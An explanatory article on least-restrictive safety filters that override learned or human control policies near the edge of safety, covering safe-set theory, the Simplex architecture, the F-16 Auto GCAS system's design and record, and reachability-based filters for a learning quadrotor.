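# Least-restrictive safety backup controllers: overriding a learned policy only near the edge of safety

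## What a least-restrictive backup controller is

A least-restrictive backup controller is a safety mechanism for a machine run by a program that isn't fully trusted. It leaves the program alone as long as the machine can still avoid every accident, and takes over only when the next action might make an accident unavoidable. Engineers have built such mechanisms for aircraft, cars, drones, walking robots and spacecraft. The approach is called run-time assurance in aerospace, while roboticists mostly speak of safety filters. Interest has grown in both fields because more of these control programs are produced by machine learning, which makes them hard to verify in advance.

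The mechanism has three parts. The *task policy* pursues the goal, such as flying a route or crossing a room. (In machine learning, a "policy" is a rule that turns the current situation into an action.) Papers also call the task policy the nominal, primary or performance controller, and it can be a neural network, a complicated planning program or a human pilot. The *backup controller* only keeps the machine out of danger or gets it out, usually by doing something simple such as braking to a standstill or hovering. The *monitor* checks the machine's state and the task policy's proposed action, then selects the command sent to the motors. The monitor and backup controller together form the *safety filter*. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the filter as a function from the current state and the proposed action to the action that the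 machine carries out. The filter's first aim is to keep the machine within its safety limits, and its second is to change the proposed action as little as the first aim allows.

The filter's main appeal is that this function does not depend on how the task policy works internally. Designers of commercial aircraft have to show that safety limits hold against any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours, which is often infeasible for a large neural network. With a filter, engineers can concentrate the most rigorous proof on the filter and need not repeat it each time someone retrains the policy. Hobbs and colleagues caution, however, that they intend the filter to add to existing confidence in the task policy, not to replace it.

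Reinforcement learning shows why a backup controller is needed. A program observes the state, tries an action and receives a numerical reward, and over many tries it shifts its policy towards the actions that earned more. The programmer supplies the reward and the list of possible actions, but usually no knowledge of how the machine moves. The program therefore has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it can't yet predict, and some of those actions cause crashes. A penalty for crashing can't prevent the first crash, because the program learns about the penalty only by crashing. Crashes in a simulator do no damage, but a real crash can destroy the robot. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) therefore calls for safety during learning as well as from the finished policy. Reinforcement learning by itself guarantees neither. *A Decade of Learning-Based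 Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) includes a table of learning methods and their guarantees, which lists "none intrinsic" for model-free reinforcement learning, the form that learns without a model of the machine.

A softer remedy is to give the learner a harm budget. The learner maximises reward while keeping the expected harm, summed over all steps, below some limit. This bounds the average harm but permits an occasional crash. Brunke and colleagues rank safety guarantees in three levels: constraints that the design only encourages (where they place the budget), constraints that hold with a stated probability, and constraints that hold at every step. A backup controller normally aims for the third level.

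### Why the monitor must look ahead

The obvious monitor checks whether the machine is breaking a rule right now, and steps in if so. For anything with momentum this is useless. Take a car driving straight at a wall, d metres away, at a speed of v metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by at most a metres per second every second. Stopping takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the car covers v²/(2a) metres before it stands still. It can avoid the wall exactly when

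v²/(2a) ≤ d.

For a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and braking at up to 5 m/s², the boundary lies 40 m from the wall. At the same speed but 30 m from the wall, the car has not hit anything or broken a rule, but even with full braking it will hit the wall at 10 m/s. A monitor that intervenes only after a rule is broken would not act until the crash.

Control theorists sort a machine's possible states into sets to define exactly where the point of no return lies. A state is the list of numbers needed to predict what the machine will do next under a given command. For the car, it is the pair (d, v), where v is never negative because the car only drives forwards.

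The **failure set** F holds the states that the machine must never enter. For the car these are the states in which it has driven into the wall:

F = {(d, v) : d < 0}.

Touching the wall at zero speed counts as a success here. For a drone in a forest, F would contain every position where the drone overlaps a tree.

The **constraint set** C holds the states that break no rule at this moment. Engineers usually write each rule as a function φ that is zero or positive while the machine obeys it, so that

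C = {x : φᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every rule i}.

The car has only one rule, with φ = d. Hobbs and colleagues describe a wingman who must stay at least 30 m from the lead aircraft, so φ is the distance between the two minus 30. A car at 30 m and 20 m/s belongs to C even though it can no longer avoid a crash, because φ is still positive. The same is true of a wingman 31 m away who is closing too fast to turn away in time.

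A **safe set** S is a part of C in which the machine can remain for ever:

for every x in S, some available control keeps x(t) in S for all t ≥ 0.

The word "available" matters because real brakes and motors have limits. The set of all parked cars is a safe set, but a car kept in it can't travel. The set of cars that could stop with half their braking force is also safe, and it is more useful because it includes moving cars.

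The **maximal safe set** M is the largest safe set there is, the one that contains all the others. Mathematicians call it the viability kernel. For the car,

M = {(d, v) : d ≥ 0 and v²/(2a) ≤ d}.

Outside M, no controller can keep the system safe. For the car, one line of algebra is enough to find M. But the computation required by standard numerical methods grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so engineers have to use a smaller set for complex machines.

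The **recoverable set** R is the usual substitute. It belongs to one particular backup controller, and it holds the states from which that controller brings the machine to a known safe resting condition without a failure on the way. Write B(t, x) for the state that the machine reaches t seconds after the backup takes over at x, and S₀ for the resting condition. Then, in the form that Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, give it,

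R = {x : B(t, x) is in C for all t from 0 to T, and B(T, x) is in S₀}.

For the car, S₀ means standing still in front of the wall. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so its S₀ may be a circle that it can fly indefinitely, and a spacecraft may use an orbit that stays clear of its neighbours. The definition is practical because a monitor can test a single state without computing the boundary of R. It simulates the backup from that state and checks whether the simulated run stays in C and ends in S₀. The length T of the simulation limits which states the monitor can certify. The car takes four seconds to stop from 20 m/s, so a monitor that simulates only two seconds can't certify any speed above 10 m/s, even with a kilometre of empty road ahead.

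For a given machine the sets nest: S₀ lies inside R, R inside M, and M inside C. (The names vary between papers, and one variation is a trap for readers. Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry (2000), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Controller Design for Hybrid Systems*, write "safe set" for the states that break no rule now, and so do Kim and colleagues. The doomed car is in the "safe set" on that usage.)

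A filter is *least-restrictive* if it intervenes only when the proposed action would take the machine out of M. Practical filters keep the machine inside R or another safe set within M, so they intervene somewhat sooner.

### What the timing and the brakes cost

A monitor on a computer acts at intervals, and the machine keeps moving in between. Suppose the monitor acts every 0.1 s, and the task policy proposes to accelerate at 3 m/s² when the car is moving at 20 m/s. If the monitor allows this, the car will have travelled 2.015 m and reached 20.3 m/s before the monitor can act again. It will then need 20.3²/10, or about 41.2 m, to stop, for a total of 43.2 m. The monitor therefore has to reject the action if the wall is nearer than 43.2 m, even though the car could still stop within 40 m if it braked immediately. Hobbs and colleagues call this calculation a probe step. It works out the state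 that the proposed action leads to and checks whether that state is safe.

The limit depends on the action the policy proposes. It would have been 42 m if the policy had proposed coasting and 40 m if it had proposed full braking. A monitor without access to the proposed action must always use the limit for the worst one, 43.2 m. The extra three metres or so are needed because the monitor acts in steps, and a faster monitor would reduce this distance.

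A weak backup restricts the task policy far more. Rearranged, the formula gives the highest speed from which the backup can still stop the car in time, √(2ad). With 50 m to the wall and brakes capable of 5 m/s², the task policy may drive at up to 22.4 m/s. Suppose the backup uses only half of that braking, perhaps for the passengers' comfort. At 2.5 m/s², the limit falls by nearly a third, to 15.8 m/s, even though the car, the road and the task policy are the same.

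*Conservatism* means intervening when the task policy would have stayed safe, and a timid backup is only one source of it. Kim and colleagues identify another: these filters usually judge safety by what the backup could do and ignore what the task policy was about to do. For example, if a side road branches off 35 m before the wall and the policy was going to slow down and take it, a backup that can only stop in a straight line will brake the car anyway. To compare how conservative filters are, Hobbs and colleagues suggest measuring how long the backup is in control, how far the filter changes the commands, when it steps in, and the volume of the safe set it leaves to the policy.

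### Switching and projecting filters

The filter described so far is a *switching filter*, which applies either the policy's command or the backup's. It is easy to build and understand, and it leaves the policy alone until very late, but its interventions are abrupt. It can also chatter, switching rapidly between the two commands. The car brakes for a tenth of a second, which brings it back just inside the boundary, then the policy accelerates and the filter brakes again. This repeated switching wears the brakes and unsettles the passengers. A common fix is to latch the backup, so that once it takes over it stays in control until the machine meets a separate release condition, such as a full stop or a human operator's approval.

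A *projecting filter* keeps the policy in the loop. When the proposed action fails the test, the filter looks for the nearest action that passes. If u is the proposal, the filter applies the action u′ that

minimises ‖u′ − u‖², subject to the safety condition.

The safety condition most often comes from a *control barrier function*, a function h that is zero or positive on a safe set and negative outside it. The condition lets h fall, but ever more slowly as it nears zero:

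dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. Since h can't fall any further once it reaches zero, the machine can't leave the set. For the car a suitable choice is h = 2ad − v². Distance shrinks at the rate v and speed grows at the rate u′, so dh/dt = −2v(a + u′), and the condition becomes a ceiling on acceleration:

u′ ≤ γ(2ad − v²)/(2v) − a.

The table below shows the two kinds of filter applied to a car at 20 m/s whose policy keeps outputting an acceleration of 3 m/s². Negative numbers mean braking.

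| Distance to wall | Switching filter, acting every 0.1 s | Projecting filter, γ = 1 | Projecting filter, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 60 m | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 50 m | 3 | −2.5 | 3 |
| 45 m | 3 | −3.75 | 1.25 |
| 40 m | −5 | −5 | −5 |

With γ = 1, the projecting filter begins to trim the policy's command 72 m from the wall, well before the switching filter intervenes. With γ = 5, it begins at 46.4 m and must then act almost as suddenly as the switching filter. So "minimally invasive", a phrase common in papers on projecting filters, refers to the size of each correction, and a filter can still make many small ones.

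Hobbs and colleagues ran this kind of comparison in simulation on a simpler vehicle, with a policy that always demanded full acceleration towards the obstacle and a filter that acted ten times a second. They tried two switching and two projecting filters. In each pair, one filter used a precomputed safe set and the other simulated its backup controller as it ran. All four kept the vehicle in similar regions, though the projecting filters were slightly more conservative because of the γ term. Precomputing the set made little difference to how the vehicle moved but a large difference to the work involved. A precomputed set needs hard mathematics beforehand, while simulation needs a good backup and a computer fast enough to run it in time. Projecting filters also need the derivatives of the motion and an optimisation at every step, and it is sensible to keep a backup controller in case the optimisation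 finds no answer.

### What the guarantee rests on

A switching filter uses a safe set S, which contains no failure states and in which the backup controller can keep the machine. At each step, the monitor passes the proposed action only if the next state lies in S. Otherwise the backup acts, which also leaves the next state in S. A machine that starts in S therefore never leaves it and never fails. This argument doesn't depend on the task policy, so the guarantee holds even if that policy is untrained, buggy or hostile.

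Everything the safety argument relies on must be true of the real machine. As Brunke and colleagues remark, safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure the designer puts into the problem.

The theorem applies only if the machine starts inside the safe set, so it doesn't cover a car that is already doing 20 m/s at 30 m when someone switches the filter on.

The model of the machine must be accurate to within a known error. If a wet road reduces braking from the rated 5 m/s² to 4 m/s², a backup that takes over at 20 m/s and 40 m from the wall, as the theory prescribes, hits the wall at 8.9 m/s. Sensor errors also matter. On a dry road, a range sensor that reads 2 m too long leads to an impact at about 4.5 m/s. Designers handle both problems by assuming the worst within stated bounds. If the brakes always deliver at least 4 m/s² and the sensor never errs by more than 2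 m, the filter can guarantee safety again by requiring v²/8 + 2 ≤ d. The boundary at 20 m/s then moves from 40 m to 52 m, and the extra 12 m are unnecessary on a dry road with a good sensor. Uncertainty in the model always reduces the policy's freedom in this way. The reduction is larger when the monitor relies on long simulations, because forecasts of the backup's path become more sensitive to noise the further ahead they reach.

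Both the monitor and the backup have to work when they are needed, a problem Hobbs and colleagues pose as "who checks the checker?" The usual answer is to keep the switching logic and the backup manoeuvre simple enough to verify thoroughly. Hobbs and colleagues also describe a way to avoid part of the problem, in which the monitor simulates every backup plan before relying on it and stores the last one that passed. The machine can follow that stored plan whenever the backup fails to produce a new one, so the backup may itself be a neural network, though the machine still needs working brakes to carry out the plan.

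The filter protects only against the failures that its designers included in F. If F includes hitting the wall but not being hit from behind, the car may stop before the wall and still be hit by a lorry behind it.

### Where the idea comes from

The architecture and the phrase "least restrictive" have separate histories, and neither began with machine learning.

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) presented the architecture, called Simplex, at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. Factories and armed forces were afraid to update their software. In one of the paper's anecdotes, a research department demonstrates an improved manufacturing process on a pilot plant, but the line manager refuses to install it because the technician who wrote the control code has left and the last attempt to change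 it stopped production. The standard protection of the time, several computers voting on each output, made things worse, because an upgrade had no effect until a majority of the computers ran it, and then a bug in it would bring down the system. Simplex lets the new controller run the plant while trusted software monitors the plant's state. Sha and colleagues divided the states into operational ones, "mishap" states that involve damage or injury, and hazardous ones in between, and they provided for a trusted "safety unit" to keep the new software within the operational states. They demonstrated the design on an inverted pendulum (a pole hinged at its base, which falls over without constant correction) and invited the audience to rewrite the control program while it ran, even with bugs. They report that the changes could improve control but not worsen it. In *The simplex architecture for safe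 on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the design to thin-film deposition in semiconductor manufacturing. Engineers still call switching filters Simplex architectures.

The phrase comes from the theory of hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete changes of mode, as an autopilot does. Lygeros, Tomlin and Sastry (1997) used it in the subtitle of a conference paper, *Multi-objective hybrid controller synthesis*. They proposed ranking a controller's objectives, finding *all* the controls that meet the most important one, and then choosing among those controls to pursue the others. Lygeros and colleagues (1999), in *Controllers for reachability specifications for hybrid systems*, named safety as the most important objective and called the resulting class of controllers least restrictive. The method produces a set of permitted actions rather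 than the single best action one would expect. In the version of Tomlin and colleagues, the set contains every action the machine can take while the state is in the interior of M. On the boundary of M, it shrinks to the actions that keep the state from leaving, whatever the wind or the other vehicles do. Tomlin and colleagues treat those outside influences as an opponent in a game who sees the controller's move before replying, so M already accounts for the worst case. They trace the mathematics to pursuit games that Rufus Isaacs studied at the RAND Corporation in the early 1950s and to a question about digital circuits that Alonzo Church posed in 1962.

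In one of their examples, two aircraft at the same altitude must stay five nautical miles apart. They have agreed to avoid each other by both turning right, flying a half circle, and resuming their course. The calculation divides their approach into three stages, according to which actions are allowed. At first they may not begin the manoeuvre, because starting it too soon would itself bring them too close. Later they may begin it whenever they like, until they reach the boundary of M, where they must begin at once.

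## Auto GCAS: the automatic pull-up in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in the F-16 fighter has one of the longest operational records of any backup controller. When the jet is about to hit the ground, Auto GCAS takes control, rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a climb and returns control to the pilot. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), NASA and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin developed the system, and the US Air Force has flown with it since 2014. Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, and the task policy it overrides is a human pilot.

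Much of the design carries over to learned policies. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) treats Auto GCAS as run-time assurance in which the pilot is the "black box", a role that a neural network could also fill. Whether a jet can still clear a ridge depends on its speed, its height and how hard it can pull up, not on who is flying. The tuning may not carry over as well, because the designers fitted the system to the way pilots behave near the ground. Pilots seldom fly close to the limit, but a learned policy might do so on every sortie.

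### An accident that warnings did not prevent

In *controlled flight into terrain*, a working aircraft hits the ground, water, trees or a building before its planned landing. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, it accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The pilot may be disoriented in cloud, focused on a target, or unconscious because a hard turn has drained the blood from the brain. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues, 2011) also includes cases where a pilot in full control flies the jet out of the maximal safe set, to a point where nothing can prevent the impact, for instance into a box canyon.

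A U.S. Air Force report on the fatal crash of a display-team F-16 in April 2018 gives an idea of the time available. The pilot pulled more than 8 g (eight times the force of gravity) and blacked out. The jet was then about 3,500 feet above the ground, pointing 68° below the horizon and losing some 640 feet every second. At that dive angle, Air Force procedures put the lowest height for a safe recovery at 2,300 feet. The jet passed it about two seconds after the blackout. The pilot came round and pulled back on the stick five seconds after the blackout, about a second before impact. (The crash can't count as a failure of Auto GCAS without evidence that the jet carried the system and had it switched on.)

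A warning would not have helped that pilot. Amy Burns, who managed AFRL's collision avoidance programme, told Air Force Magazine in 2015 that engineers had put six warning systems on the F-16 before Auto GCAS. None could help an unconscious pilot. They also went off too early, which annoyed conscious pilots into ignoring them or switching them off. Burns said the accident rate per flight hour had not changed.

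### One cycle of the system

Before take-off the pilot loads a digital map of ground heights. In flight, the software then repeats the same few steps, which Burns and Lockheed Martin describe in similar terms:

1. Satellite and inertial navigation (the second tracks the jet's motion with onboard sensors) locate the aircraft on the map.
2. The software scans the map ahead and reduces the landscape to a two-dimensional profile of its highest points.
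3. It predicts the path that the jet would follow if a recovery began.
4. It compares that path with the profile. If the path stays clear, the pilot keeps full control.
5. If the path is about to touch the profile, converging chevrons appear on the pilot's head-up display and a warning sounds. Should the pilot not react, the flight computer rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
6. Once the jet is on a safe path, the computer releases the controls.

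This is the test for the recoverable set, with the roll and pull as the backup controller.

Earlier systems used a fixed altitude, and a little mechanics explains why AFRL abandoned it. Suppose a jet dives at an angle γ below the horizon at a steady speed V, and the computer pulls n g. The dive angle then shrinks at the rate g(n − cos γ)/V while the jet loses height at the rate V sin γ. Dividing the second by the first and integrating until the jet is level gives the height the pull-up needs:

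h = (V²/g) · ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)].

For a 5 g pull this comes to:

| Dive angle | Height needed at 150 m/s | Height needed at 250 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 9 m | 24 m |
| 30° | 76 m | 210 m |
| 60° | 270 m | 750 m |

A real recovery needs more height, because the jet must first roll upright and build up the pull, but the heights still differ by a factor of more than 80. No single floor can therefore both permit shallow low-level flying and protect a jet in a steep, fast dive. Air Force Magazine reports that the F-22's managers nevertheless chose a simpler version, which kept the automatic manoeuvre but replaced the terrain scan with a preset altitude.

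### How late is late enough

AFRL had pilots fly toward the ground at many dive and bank angles to find out when a takeover would interfere with their flying. Burns said the pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The team therefore set Auto GCAS to act later, with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time left.

The second pair of numbers must mean the time left before the pull-up would no longer work, not the time to impact. In the 60° dive at 250 m/s, a jet 0.8 seconds from impact is only about 170 m up, and the pull-up needs 750 m. The comparison with the pilots' 1.5 seconds makes sense only if that figure is measured to the same moment. If so, an alert pilot would start to recover at least 0.7 seconds before the computer does.

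The automatic pull-up uses 5 g, although the F-16's flight controls allow about 9 g. By the formula, a 9 g pull out of the same dive would need some 390 m instead of 750 m. The recoverable set of the 5 g manoeuvre is therefore much smaller than the maximal safe set, so the filter is conservative in theory. In practice this restricts pilots very little, since they don't want to fly in the states that only the larger set includes. An AI agent flying a fighter, like those on the X-62A test aircraft, has no tendency to avoid those states unless it learns one in training, so its designers would have to measure again how often the takeover interfered with its flying.

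### Why preventing the crash ranks third

The designers gave Auto GCAS three requirements in strict order. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, an account written for the Air Force, sets them out:

- *Do no harm.* The system must not make the aircraft lose controlled flight, exceed what the aircraft or pilot can stand, or put either in danger.
- *Do not interfere.* It must stay in the background while the pilot flies low, attacks ground targets, dogfights or flies in close formation.
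- *Prevent collisions.* It must steer the aircraft away from the ground.

This ordering only partly departs from the theory. Lygeros and colleagues put safety first and let a controller pursue everything else with whatever freedom remained, while Auto GCAS puts its whole purpose, preventing ground collisions, last. But "do no harm" is also a safety requirement, because a needless 5 g climb in close formation could throw the jet into its neighbour.

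Because of the history of the six warning systems, Whitcomb and colleagues rank preventing *nuisances*, interventions that the pilot didn't need, above recovering the aircraft. A pilot who experiences too many nuisances will switch the system off, and it then protects nobody. Hobbs and Li cite a study in which one pilot expected pilots to switch the automation off after a single mistake. The safety of the fleet therefore depends on both how often the system works when needed and how many pilots leave it on. Taking over earlier makes the system work more often when needed, but can lead many pilots to switch it off.

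Whitcomb and colleagues used a pilot-activated recovery system, in which the pilot starts the automatic manoeuvre, to base their nuisance criteria on pilots' own judgement. Hobbs and Li add that the threshold should be adjustable, since an intervention that spoils one mission may be welcome on another.

The ordering makes uncertainty in the map or position harder to handle. The usual remedy is a wider safety margin, but a wide margin produces nuisances. In the steep dive above, 0.25 seconds corresponds to only about 54 m of height, which has to cover every error in the map, the navigation and the prediction of the jet's path. Better data solved this problem. Shapiro writes that the system became fully functional in the early 1990s, after years of testing and improvements in digital mapping.

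### The record

The Air Force could have had Auto GCAS much earlier. According to Shapiro, it halted the programme based on data about disoriented pilots flying into the ground. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed that data and found that it counted accidents without the flying hours needed to calculate accident rates. Mapes added the hours and concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure. He also calculated that each dollar spent on Auto GCAS would save $65 worth of aircraft.

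AFRL and its partners made 103 research test flights, finishing in 2010. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. If those pull-ups were independent and typical of real emergencies, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 550 fails. This is good evidence that the manoeuvre works when the equipment is working, but it does not provide the one-in-a-billion assurance that designers of commercial aircraft seek.

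The Air Force began fitting the system to its newer F-16s in September 2014. It made its first save that November, when a pilot attacking a ground target dived too low, and its second less than two months later over the Mediterranean. By November 2023, when Hobbs and Li published their paper, it had saved 13 pilots in 12 F-16s.

In December 2026, Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch, still gave the count as "at least 13" pilots and 12 aircraft when announcing that Israel would install the system on its own F-16s (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). Maariv, in *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*, reports that the defence ministry signed the contract, worth tens of millions of dollars.

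AFRL moved the technology to the F-35 in 2019, and in 2026 the US Navy was preparing to install it on its F/A-18E/F Super Hornets and EA-18 Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS …*. Older F-16s take longer because their analogue flight computers have no software to update, so engineers must first add digital processors. In January 2026, Taiwan lost one of its upgraded older F-16s, which did not yet have the system, in the sea. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, in *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026), reports that the air force now expects to finish the installation at the end of 2028, two years late.

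### Who counts a save

The published counts of pilots and aircraft saved come from the organisations that built, bought or sell the system, and they differ slightly. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page, lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because it is older than the other sources. It is unclear whether the count has stayed the same since 2023 because nobody has needed saving or because nobody has updated it.

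Counting a save also means judging what would have happened without the system, which is easier in some cases than in others. Shapiro describes a clear case, in which a student blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g and fell from over three miles up to below 4,400 feet. The instructor, shouting "recover" over the radio from another jet, saw the aircraft right itself and couldn't tell whether the student or the computer had done it. The recording from the head-up display later showed that the student had been unconscious, so the computer had made the recovery.

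The first save is less clear-cut. That pilot was awake, helped with the recovery and pulled 7 g. Air Force Magazine gives the lowest point as just over 500 feet in one passage and 1,680 feet in another. By pulling harder than the computer, a conscious pilot can start the recovery later and still miss the ground. In the 60° dive at 250 m/s, a 9 g pull can start more than a second and a half later than a 5 g pull. Some of the conscious pilots in the tally might therefore have survived unaided.

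The tally also lacks a denominator, which is the defect Mapes found in the old accident data. A count of thirteen lives saved isn't enough to work out the rate of ground collisions per flight hour before and after 2014, the measure Burns used to judge the six warning systems, or how many needless pull-ups pilots put up with. The count also can't confirm the developer's estimate, on AFRL's page, that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain.

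### When it could not help

In May 2023 an F-16 took off from Osan in South Korea into thick cloud and partly lost electrical power 11 seconds later. Within another 30 seconds the inertial navigation, parts of the pilot's displays and Auto GCAS had all failed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024) summarises the investigation, which found that the main and standby instruments showed different horizons, and that the pilot became disoriented and ejected at 710 feet. The investigators noted that the power problem had also prevented an automatic recovery. The pilot survived, but the crash destroyed the $29 million aircraft.

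Seven months later, another F-16 from the same base, Kunsan, crashed into the Yellow Sea after its combined satellite and inertial navigation unit failed in cloud, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024). The article doesn't report what Auto GCAS did, but the system probably could not have acted, because it relies on that kind of data to locate the jet on its map.

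These crashes show that the same fault can make a collision likely and disable the protection against it. Losing navigation in cloud disorients the pilot and can also disable Auto GCAS. The two failures aren't independent, so the chance that both happen isn't simply the product of their separate chances. This matters for any safety filter. For example, the failures of a neural network and its monitor aren't independent if they share a sensor.

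Auto GCAS's designers deliberately let the pilot override it or switch it off, although this weakens its protection. A trained pilot may know something that the map doesn't show, and pilots more readily accept a machine that can take the controls if they can overrule it. Giving an untrusted learned policy the same ability would void the safety guarantee, which has to hold whatever the policy does, so any override would have to belong to someone else.

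### From the ground to other aircraft

Auto GCAS's failure set does not include collisions with other aircraft, which by AFRL's count cause 24% of F-16 operational losses. AFRL developed a second system to prevent these collisions, the Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System (Auto ACAS), mainly for training flights, where most of them happen.

Auto ACAS, which prevents collisions between aircraft, can't rely on a pull-up alone, because pulling up could cause a collision. It chooses among nine manoeuvres: a "bunt" that pushes the nose down to pass below the other aircraft, a "maintain" that locks the controls until the danger is over, and seven combinations of roll and pull. The jets exchange data through pods that F-16s often already carry in training, and their computers coordinate which manoeuvre each jet will fly. Like Auto GCAS, the system takes over only at the last possible moment.

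Tomlin and colleagues treated the other aircraft as an opponent that always makes the worst possible move. Jets that cooperate don't need that assumption, so each can wait longer before overriding its pilot. But this works only between aircraft that carry the equipment. A link between F-16s could not have prevented a collision mentioned by Air Force Magazine, in which an F-16 hit a civilian Cessna and both people in the Cessna died.

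Running both systems in one jet created a further problem, because a pull-up that clears a hill may put the jet in another aircraft's path, and a dive below another aircraft may fly it into the ground. To address this, AFRL and Lockheed Martin combined the two systems into Auto ICAS. Its air-collision part must account for terrain and its ground-collision part for nearby aircraft, with an order of priority for when their commands conflict.

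## A quadrotor that learned in flight inside a computed safe set

Auto GCAS guards a trained pilot who rarely flies near the limit. Claire Tomlin, one of the control theorists behind the two-aircraft example above, and colleagues at Berkeley and Stanford used a filter for a harder task, protecting a small drone while a reinforcement learning algorithm was still learning to fly it. The drone was a quadrotor, a helicopter with four rotors, flying indoors between a floor and a ceiling. A computer, rather than an engineer, derived its backup manoeuvre, along with the maximal safe set, from a model of the drone, using a method called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

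The work grew in stages. Gillula (2013), in *Guaranteeing safe online machine learning via reachability analysis*, describes a test in which a quadrotor always had to keep a ground vehicle in view while building a model of how the vehicle moved. Gillula and Tomlin (2012), in *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, used an algorithm that learned an altitude controller on the real drone. The learned controller outperformed the one they had tuned by hand. Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues (2014), in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, added a check for when the model is wrong. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, combined these methods and tested them in three flights.

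### Computing the safe set

For vertical flight the state has two numbers, the height z and the upward speed v. Fisac and colleagues modelled the motion as

dz/dt = v,  dv/dt = k·u + k₀ − 9.8 + d(z, v),

where u is the thrust command, between 0 and 1. They found k and k₀ by running the rotors with the drone on a scale and reading how much lighter it became. The last term, d, is the *disturbance*, which covers every force that the model leaves out. Akametalu (2017), in *Provably Correct Learning*, lists an unknown payload, the effect of flying close to the ground, and nonlinearities. Nobody knows d exactly, so the method assumes only that it stays within a stated range, at first ±1.5 m/s² at every height and speed.

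The calculation starts from a function l(x) that measures how far a state x is from failure. It is positive in the constraint set and negative in the failure set. The room was 2.8 m high, so for a quadrotor at height z, l is the smaller of z and 2.8 − z. A flight's score is the lowest value l reaches, and a negative score means a crash.

Next comes a game of the kind that Isaacs studied. The controller chooses the thrust to make the score as high as possible, and an imaginary opponent chooses d, within its range, to make the score as low as possible. The *value function* V gives the score when both play perfectly from the state x:

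V(x) = min over d, max over u, of the lowest l(x(t)) for all t ≥ 0.

V(x) is therefore the closest the drone will come to the floor or ceiling in the worst case, if it flies as well as it can from state x. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the maximal safe set M for that range of disturbances.

Suppose, for illustration, that full thrust accelerates the drone upwards at 5 m/s² when d is zero. The opponent can take away 1.5 of that, which leaves 3.5 m/s² for braking. The formula for the car then applies, and for a drone falling near the floor

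V = z − v²/7.

At a falling speed of 2 m/s, V reaches zero 57 cm above the floor. If d were known to be zero, the boundary would be 17 cm lower, at 40 cm.

Most machines have no such formula, so a computer works out V on a grid of states. It begins by setting V equal to l everywhere. It then goes over the grid again and again, replacing each value by

V_new(x) = min{ l(x), max over u, min over d, of V_old(x′) },

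where x′ is the state a short time later. Each pass looks one step further ahead. Take the drone at 30 cm, falling at 2 m/s. With steps of 0.1 s, its value goes from 0.30 to 0.12 to −0.03 and settles at −0.27 after six passes. The drone is still in the air, but even its best flight would end 27 cm below floor level.

As the time step shrinks towards zero, the update becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation,

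min{ l(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u, min over d, of ∇V · f(x, u, d) } = 0,

with V = l at the final time. Here f is the model of the motion and ∇V is the slope of V with respect to the state. At every state, at least one of the two terms is zero. If the first is zero, the drone is at its closest to failure right now. If the second is zero, the closest approach still lies ahead, and V stays constant while both sides play their best moves.

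### The switching rule

While V(x) > 0, the filter passes the task policy's action through unchanged. Once V(x) reaches zero, it applies the *optimal safe action*, the one that raises V fastest against the worst disturbance. This is full thrust for the falling drone and zero thrust for a drone rising towards the ceiling. Fisac and colleagues stored V and the safe actions in look-up tables, so the filter needed very little computation in flight.

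The drone can leave M only by crossing its boundary, where V = 0. At every point on that boundary, some action keeps V from falling for any disturbance d in the assumed range. The task policy can therefore take any action in the interior, including switching off the rotors. No controller can guarantee safety outside M, so the rule is least-restrictive for that range of d.

On the boundary, the rule is slightly stricter than necessary. Any action that stops V from falling would be enough, so the filter could pick the one nearest to the task policy's proposal, as a projecting filter does. Fisac and colleagues preferred the optimal safe action because it gives the greatest predicted gain in V, which helps when the model may be somewhat wrong. Applying that action everywhere would be far too cautious, since it never lets V fall. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's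 Maximum Principle* (2026) describes a compromise, borrowed from control barrier functions, that lets V fall as long as the machine is far from the boundary. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) applies the rule to machines that change mode, with a filter that first checks a proposed change of mode and then the continuous action that follows it.

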